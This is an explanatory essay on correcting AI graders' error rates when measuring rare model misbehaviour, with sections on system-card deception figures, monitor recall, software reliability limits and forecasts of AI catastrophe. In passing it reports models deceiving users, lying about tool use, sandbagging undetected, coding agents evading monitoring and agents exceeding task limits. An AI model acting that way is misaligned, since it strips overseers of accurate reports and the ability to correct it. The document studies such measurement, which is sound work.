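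PPI also requires the audited sample to have the same mix of events and non-events as the record, or to be reweighted to match it. Auditors of rare events often include extra events on purpose. If half of the audited conversations were real events and both error rates were 2%, the judge's misses and false alarms would cancel in the audit. PPI would then estimate zero bias and leave the recorded rate at 2.1%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate avoids this problem because it requires only that the error rates be the same in the audit and the record. Lee and colleagues show this advantage in simulations where the audit's true rate differs from the record's.

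That condition can fail when the same error rates are used to correct two models' scores. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as a team might if it had already audited an older model.

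Gemma's true accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives estimates of this difference, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
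| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate audits | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw comparison favored the wrong model because the judges' error rates differed between the two models. Mistral Large, for example, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the false lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. When the error rates are shared, *a* cancels out of the difference between the corrected scores, so the correction just divides the raw difference by 1 − *a* − *m*, which can enlarge a false lead but never reverse it.

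Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. Its intervals for Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large both extended well above the true lead of 4.8 points, and the Mistral Large interval did not include it.

Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − *a* − *m* for each model, and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a strong warning against applying the same error rates to both models, but a small difference does not guarantee that doing so is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between them, yet shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Uncorrected scores can also give an accurate comparison by luck. On the law questions,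 Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, but the difference between them was almost exactly right.

For any model graded with another model's error rates, the bias in the corrected rate is

[(1 − *p*)Δ*a* − *p*Δ*m*] / (1 − *a* − *m*),

where Δ*a* and Δ*m* are the first model's error rates minus the borrowed ones. In Fiedler's biology case most answers were correct, so the difference in misses did most of the damage. For rare events *p* is close to zero, and the difference in false alarms is nearly all that matters. Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations, but one has a blunter style, and the grader's false alarm rate is 2.2% for it and 2% for the other. Correcting both with 2% gives estimates of 0.3% and 0.1%, so the blunter chatbot looks three times as dangerous.

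### When the correction fails

Error rates often depend on how hard an item is. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes people reviewing alarms from machines that monitor industrial vibration. The study put the reviewers' false alarm rate at 5% to 10% for clear cases, but the rate was 57.9% in a blind test on the hardest cases. The researchers therefore corrected each pool of cases separately and used a false alarm rate of 15% to 30% for the pool with many hard cases. With that range, if reviewers recorded events in 30% of the pool and missed none, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 18%.

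The most tempting shortcut for rare events, measuring the false alarm rate on easy or artificial non-events, can make the corrected rate far too high. If the chatbot's reviewer wrongly flags 1% of conversations written for the audit but 2% of real ones, the corrected rate is (0.021 − 0.01) / 0.97, or 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this error at Pinterest by drawing the audit from the same random sampling scheme as the record. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had to apply error rates from comparisons involving AI reviews to comparisons between two human reviews, and it calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

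When grader errors depend on the forecast, the correction can move the score further from the true value. In the earlier example, the model was 99% confident and right 90% of the time, but the grader tended to make the same mistakes and recorded 98.7% of the answers as right. An analyst who assumed ordinary 2% error rates would correct this to 100.7% and conclude that the model was slightly underconfident.

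Drift in error rates has the same effect as measuring them on the wrong items. When the recorded rate suddenly rises at Pinterest, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts. If the labeler's behavior has changed, the team measures the error rates again and corrects the recorded rate for the affected days. This check can miss small changes because they don't trigger an alert.

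Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate, but apply the correction when the estimated false alarm rate, *a*, exceeds about a tenth of the recorded rate. The correction becomes less reliable as false alarms make up more of the recorded rate, which is also when it is most needed. At the one-tenth threshold, a 10% mistake in *a* changes the corrected rate by about 1%. In the chatbot example, where *a* is 95% of the recorded rate, the same mistake changes the corrected rate by about 200%.

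*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, uses a judge that flags too many violations. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only violations that a program verified, and an uncorrected estimate that includes the judge's flags. It appropriately reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, to show how much the result depends on the judge's errors. For the chatbot, a similar report would give the recorded rate of 2.1% and a corrected rate for each plausible value of *a*. If *a* is between 1.9% and 2.1%, the corrected rate is between zero and 0.2%, before allowing for sampling error.

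## Measuring rare harmful behaviour in AI systems

AI developers now publish estimates of how often their models misbehave and how often users show signs of distress. Many of these estimates are below 0.1%, and developers seldom publish the grader's false alarm rate alongside them.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress.

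| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI says its system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't report the system's false positive or false negative rate. If 100 of a million messages showed real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught all of them but had a false positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 1,000 other messages. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct, and the measured rate would be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%.

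OpenAI's own detector is probably better than this. If the published 0.01% is the share of messages flagged, the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.01%, because false alarms are part of that share. But the true rate could still be close to zero, if nearly all the flags are false alarms, or 0.02%, if none are and the detector misses half of the real cases.

False alarms distort the figures for users more than those for messages, because a user who sends many messages has many chances to trigger one. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. False alarms would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged, but they would affect about 0.05% of users, which is most of the published 0.07%. The effect would be smaller if the false alarms came mainly from a few people, such as novelists writing about mental illness.

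OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies to difficult conversations were desirable. If they erred independently, and equally often in both directions, each was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. This error rate can't be applied to the detector, which has a different task. A detector with a 15% false alarm rate would flag about 15% of all messages, 1,500 times the published rate for psychosis or mania. The clinicians' errors are relevant to OpenAI's claim that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. Random errors of this size would make a real improvement look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created the result.

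Scores on deliberately hard tests don't measure failure rates in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that failures on a new mental-health test fell from 73% of replies to 7%, a 90% reduction. For difficult mental-health conversations in real traffic, OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction. The test probably exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates don't represent average traffic.

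### Sampling rare replies more efficiently

Rare misbehavior is hard to measure partly because many replies are needed to see any. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. From 500 replies, they can estimate the chance that a model will answer a particular request harmfully, even when that chance is around 1 in 10,000.

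The replies come from an altered version of the model that behaves badly much more often. Each reply gets a weight *w*, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With *k* replies, the estimate is

(1/*k*) × the sum of *w* over the replies judged harmful.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. A harmful reply then has an average weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. Of 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 replies had come from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none would have been harmful.

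Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests, and compared its estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary replies to each request. The estimates generally agreed, and the method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The comparison is weak for the rarest behavior, as they acknowledge, because one harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

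Importance sampling doesn't reduce the judge's errors. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a judge, which is another language model, will classify the reply as harmful. If the true rate is 0.01% and the judge has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the estimates will average 0.11%, just as they would with ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues list judge errors among the method's limitations and note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully without being detected.

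False alarms can also be harder to notice with this method. In the example above, a harmless reply has an average weight of about 2, because the original model gives harmless replies twice as often as the altered one. One false alarm among the 250 harmless replies therefore adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 22% of runs would contain at least one false alarm, and the others would look accurate. An analyst can guard against these errors by reading the flagged replies with the largest weights.

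Angell and colleagues report probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion for some requests. The judge would flag ordinary replies at that rate only if it almost never made a mistake, and 1,000 replies are far too few to establish that its error rate is so low.

Judge errors also accumulate when researchers send the same request many times. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Over that many attempts, a judge with a false alarm rate of only 0.01% would wrongly flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge appears to have done better than this, because only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, produced a flag. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge's false alarm rate was at most about 0.002%.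 If it was as accurate on Llama's replies, most of the requests in the 74% did receive a harmful reply.

These are probabilities for particular requests, and they don't measure how often a deployed model misbehaves. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and their prediction was accurate. But they split the requests at random, so both groups contained versions of the same questions. New questions from real users would be a harder test.

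### System cards that report the grader's accuracy

In a system card, a developer describes a model and the tests it ran on that model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of deception, which includes a model's false claims about what it has done. A monitor checked the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged 4.8% of replies from o3, an older model, and 2.1% of replies from gpt-5-thinking.

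OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision, the share of flags that are correct, at 81%, and its recall, the share of deceptive replies it catches, at 84%. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall gives a true rate of about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The correction changes little because the false flags and missed replies nearly cancel.

This calculation assumes that precision was the same in real traffic as in the internal dataset where OpenAI measured it, but precision falls as deception becomes rarer. A better method is to work out the false alarm rate *a* and use the Rogan–Gladen formula. If a share *s* of the internal dataset was deceptive, then

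*a* = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *s* / (1 − *s*).

OpenAI doesn't give *s*, so the table shows the results for several values.

| Deceptive share of dataset | False alarm rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 19.7% | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because a monitor with a 19.7% false alarm rate would have flagged far more than 2.1% of replies. Either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary ones. Both explanations are plausible because developers often build balanced datasets or fill them with difficult cases. Publishing the monitor's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would show which explanation is correct.

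In every possible row of the table, gpt-5-thinking is less deceptive than o3, and the improvement is larger than the 56% fall in the flagged rate. The true rate for gpt-5-thinking is much less certain and varies fourfold across the table.

Some of the flags also depend on what counts as deception. In one category, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 because it omitted citations that its instructions required. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

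Other published accuracy figures can't be used to correct a measured error rate. For factual errors, the GPT-5 system card reports that its grader and human reviewers agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the grader tended to be right more often than the humans. But an agreement rate doesn't separate the grader's false alarms from its misses, which a correction would require.

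Very precise figures can give a false impression of accuracy. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated before release that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. That implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. A grader with a false alarm rate of 0.047% would record about that many even if there were none. After release, Williams and colleagues recorded 63.4 per 100,000 in real traffic, or 99.9366% without a violation. The last two digits of the original estimate were therefore of very little use to readers.

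### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may be required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this standard fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

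Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the trend doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyzed, removing six faults cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 faults removed to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because each successive fault causes failures less often than the one before.

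Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Their argument can be put in terms of separate trials. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate, treats every value as equally likely, and then sees *n* trials without a failure. The chance that the next *n* trials will also be free of failures is

(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1),

which is about one half. By this reasoning, a million clean conversations give only even odds that the next million will be clean. Raising the odds to 99.9% would take about a billion. Engineers who have other good evidence that the system is safe can start from a more favorable assumption, but then most of their confidence comes from that evidence and not from the tests.

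Language models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once and popular models answer billions of queries a day. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion replies with no failures. A widely used model could produce that many within days, but only after release.

Grading is then the bottleneck. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. A grader with a false alarm rate of 0.001% would flag 30,000 of three billion harmless replies. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per forecasting question. At that rate, checking the flagged replies would take 6,500 hours, or 650,000 hours if the false alarm rate were 0.1%.

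In software engineering, a test oracle is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, studied oracles that miss some failures. They found that testing can still support very low limits on the failure rate, but the usual calculation overstates the confidence in those limits. More testing may not be able to raise that confidence to the desired level unless the engineer makes very strong assumptions about the oracle.

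A known miss rate is easy to allow for, as in the adjusted rule of three. It is harder when we don't know what the grader misses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's failure rate is unacceptably high, and an independent 10% chance that the grader can't recognize this kind of failure at all. There is then a 2% chance that both are true, and clean tests can't make this combination less likely relative to the 80% chance that the model is safe. Even after unlimited clean tests, the chance of an unacceptable failure rate is 2 / (2 + 80), or about 2.4%.

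Deliberate concealment would be a failure of this kind. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as acknowledging in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably not catch the model secretly underperforming on purpose.

### Trends under the same grader

A developer who can't measure a rate may still be able to show that it changed. If a grader has the same error rates on two models, its false alarms add nearly the same amount to both recorded rates, so a real reduction looks smaller in percentage terms than it is. Suppose the recorded rate of bad replies falls from 10 per 1,000 to 3.5, a reduction of 65%. If 2 per 1,000 are false alarms both times and the grader misses nothing, the true rate fell from 8 to 1.5, a reduction of 81%.

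Using the same grader on several models also gives an upper bound on its false alarm rate, which can't be much higher than the lowest rate it records for any of them. Williams and colleagues recorded 0.1 cases of extremist content per 100,000 replies from GPT-5 and 4.6 from GPT-5.4. If the false alarm rate was the same for both models, nearly all of the GPT-5.4 cases are real. For harassment, GPT-5 again had the lowest recorded rate, at 32.0 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4 had 63.4. By the same reasoning, at least about half of the GPT-5.4 harassment cases are real.

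A grader's error rates can differ between models even when its instructions stay the same. Fiedler's judges had very different error rates on two models, and a much smaller difference can create a false trend when the behavior is rare. Williams and colleagues recorded a rate of lying about tools that rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. An increase of 0.14 percentage points in the false alarm rate would explain the entire change. This could happen if the newer model described its work in a way that confused the grader.

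Detecting such an increase directly would require about 10,000 reliably labelled honest replies from each model. It is much easier to have people check 100 random flags from each model, without telling them which model wrote each reply. If most of the flags are real in both groups, false alarms can't explain the rise.

Changes in the miss rate are harder to check, and they can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose two models each deceive users in 1% of replies, but the monitor catches 84% of cases from the first and 60% from the second. Ignoring false alarms, the recorded rates are 0.84% and 0.60%, so the second model appears to deceive users 29% less often.

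The GPT-5 card reports less deception for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and a change in how often the monitor misses deception probably doesn't explain the difference. For the two models to be equally deceptive, the monitor's recall would have had to drop from 84% for o3 to about 37% for gpt-5-thinking. In April 2026 OpenAI added to the card a comparison of the two models on 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning. On average, gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3. These evaluations cover much more than deception in ordinary conversations, but they suggest that recall did not drop by a large amount.

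However, OpenAI more recently reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Guan, Wang and colleagues had already warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training methods, data or scale might weaken this kind of monitoring. A lower rate of flagged deception in Astra would therefore be weak evidence that the model is more honest, unless OpenAI also measured the monitor's recall on Astra's replies.

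A developer who tests the monitor on known cases of misbehavior would have to take those cases from the new model, because it may misbehave in ways that are harder to recognize than the old examples.

Recorded rates also vary for reasons unrelated to a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions during deployment may explain some of this. Someone comparing one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

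### Upper limits and confirmed counts

A low recorded rate can support an upper limit on the true rate even when it can't support an estimate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organization Transluce, used model judges to look for severe misbehavior in about 8,600 real coding sessions. The judges flagged monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work.

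A figure of 0.0% could mean zero or one recorded case. With one case, the 95% upper limit on the recorded rate is about 0.13%. If the judge detects at least half of severe cases, the true rate in Transluce's sessions is below about 0.26%. The judge's false alarm rate on those sessions is also at most about 0.13%. If the judge was equally accurate on the public dataset, false alarms make up at most about 7% of the cases it found there. The public sessions may have been harder to judge, but it found only about 95 cases in them (1.9% of 4,990 sessions), few enough for people to check every one.

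Williams and colleagues set a similar limit for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to look for. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 replies. A behavior that occurs in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic, which supports an upper limit of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, for any single new kind. If the audit could detect only half of the cases and had to detect 10 to identify a new kind, the limit would double.

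Checking flags by hand gives a lower limit on the true rate. The grader flagged GPT-5.4's replies for lying about tools at a rate of 207 per 100,000. If reviewers checked 100 of these flags at random and confirmed 80, the confirmed rate would be about 165 per 100,000, whatever the grader's false alarm rate. With sampling error, it would be between about 145 and 180. The true rate could be higher because the grader misses some cases, but if other tests show that it catches at least half of them, the true rate is at most about 360. The developer could then report a range of 145 to 360 per 100,000, which is less precise than the recorded rate of 207 but much easier to defend.

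## Judging forecasts of AI catastrophe

A developer can count rare failures over millions of conversations, but a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 gets only one label, decades from now. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to record it.

### The forecasts in dispute

The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent about four months making forecasts, arguing about them in teams and revising them. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

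The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, held an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks reading and debating. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final medians differ by a factor of 167. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

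The institute has surveyed experts regularly since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability by 2100 of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the 2022 tournament, which did not specify the speed of progress, AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe on this scale at 12% and superforecasters put it at about 2%.

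All these numbers depend on who answers and how the question is worded. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. The wording can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if people had to give a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million if they had to give odds and saw examples such as the chance of dying from lightning. In the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but had no data on how much smaller.

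Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how estimates of a 10% or 20% chance of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026. Some people who quote such figures use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be forecasting different events.

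### Why no calibration table can settle them

Suppose a resolver in 2101 records that AI caused no existential catastrophe. The skeptics had given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, so the record favors the skeptics by a factor of only 1.25. Someone who started with even odds between the two forecasts would now be about 56% confident in the skeptics' forecast. For the tournament's extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%, the factor would be 1.03.

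A calibration table needs many such outcomes. For the evidence to favor the skeptics by 20 to 1, about 14 independent centuries like this one would have to pass without catastrophe. Distinguishing a 0.38% forecast from a 3% forecast equally well would take about 112. Forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics can't easily supply the missing outcomes. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high ones for the other dangers, so their forecasts on different topics are not independent tests of their judgment.

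A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favoring the concerned group by 167 to 1. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody could record it, so the miss rate would be 100%. If there were also no false alarms, the recorded rate would be zero whatever the true rate, and a proper scoring rule would give its best score to a forecast of zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues count as a catastrophe both extinction and a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A resolver could see such a collapse begin but would have to wait a million years to confirm that it qualified.

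*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and by then it may be too late to act on the answers.

### What the resolved questions show

Several of the 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025 were about AI, which had progressed faster than both groups expected. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities the groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

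| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result is the most striking, but one surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave a 2.3% probability to each of 38 independent events would see at least one of them happen 59% of the time. A wrong label is unlikely to explain such a prominent result.

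The four outcomes aren't independent, because all of them depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but if they amount to a single event, the factor is closer to 2.5. That is still some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of climate technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

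The lack of a significant correlation between this accuracy and views on long-run risk doesn't show much, because there were few questions and the groups differed little in accuracy. The questions might also have tested the wrong thing. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave AI a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. They disagreed mostly about what happens afterwards: how quickly AI goes far beyond human abilities, how often it develops dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Benchmark scores provide no direct evidence about the last three.

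### Whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists

One question due to resolve in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar shows that the 9% is the median of only five forecasts. Among all the experts who answered, including specialists in other risks, the median was 3%.

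The question asks whether Bostrom says that AGI exists, so the resolver can label it correctly even if Bostrom's standard for AGI is too generous or too strict. But anyone who reads the forecast as a probability of AGI has to account for Bostrom's errors as well as the resolver's.

The resolver could raise a false alarm by mistaking a hedged remark, such as "in some sense we already have AGI", for an affirmation. It could also miss a real affirmation if Bostrom makes it in an obscure interview. The audit of general forecasting questions estimated a false alarm rate of 2.8%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 7.7%, and a miss rate of 6.7%. The table applies those rates to this question.

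| False alarm rate | Chance of a recorded "yes" if 1% is right | If 9% is right | How strongly a "yes" favors 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 9 to 1 |
| 0.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 7 to 1 |
| 2.8% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 3 to 1 |
| 7.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 1.8 to 1 |

At the middle rate, the chance of a false "yes" is nearly three times the superforecasters' 1% forecast. If that forecast is right, about three in four recorded "yes" answers would be wrong. A recorded "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.08 to 1 in every row, so an accurate resolver matters mainly if the answer is "yes".

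The true error rate for this question could be lower, because the resolver can ask Bostrom. A written question shortly before the deadline, with a fixed definition of AGI and a published reply, would remove most of the doubt. Without that, the meaning of "affirms" is about as open to dispute as whether Zelenskyy's jacket was part of a suit.

Forecasters seem to have treated Bostrom's statement and the arrival of AGI as different events. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that by 2050 he would affirm that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of them gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or a comparably profound transformation. They may have expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard, or their answers may have been inconsistent.

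### When the argument behind a low probability is wrong

Some catastrophe estimates come from a calculation instead of a forecaster's judgment, and a calculation can be wrong too. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

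P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although a wrong dose can kill. Experts can also leave something out of a model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected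 the contribution of lithium-7.

The formula has the same form as the one for a grader's recorded rate. Let *c* be the calculated probability, ε the chance that the argument is flawed and *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(*X*) = ε*r* + (1 − ε)*c*,

which is *q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*p* with *c* in place of *p*, *a* = ε*r* and *m* = ε(1 − *r*). When *c* is far below ε*r*, it hardly affects the result. In the example above, it makes no practical difference whether the report calculated one in a billion or one in a trillion.

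The analogy does not extend to correcting the number. An analyst subtracts a grader's false alarms because they are not real events, but has to keep the term ε*r* because it is part of the real risk. Auditors can also measure a grader's false alarm rate, whereas nobody has a collection of failed arguments about the end of the world from which to measure *r*.

Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis for the RHIC, an American collider, put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter called strangelets below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

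The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions with cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that no one would be left to record the Earth's destruction, so people would always find that it had survived, even in a dangerous universe. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on further assumptions that could be wrong.

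Ord and colleagues calculate that, with 6.5 billion people at risk, keeping the expected number of deaths from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 1,000 requires ε*r* to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw (ε) is one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw (*r*) must be below 0.15%. They found no substantive argument for a figure that low and called for further analysis. The LHC has since run without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low enough, since a one-in-a-million risk would almost always turn out the same way.

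Ord and colleagues argue that an error in the argument for a very small risk is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any alternative to a calculated risk of one in a billion is higher. When the calculated probability is close to 1, doubt about the argument would lower the estimate. They also allow for error in their own method. Even with a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined probability in the example is about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the report's figure.

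The formula's weak point is *r*, because a catastrophe can be unlikely even if the safety argument is flawed. If *r* were also one in a billion, the estimate would not change. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust a tiny calculated probability, but not a better estimate. Further independent arguments help more. The LHC's safety analysis argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a billion. If a tenth of each argument's failures came from a mistake common to all three, they would all fail about one time in 10,000. Shared mistakes limit the benefit of extra graders in the same way.

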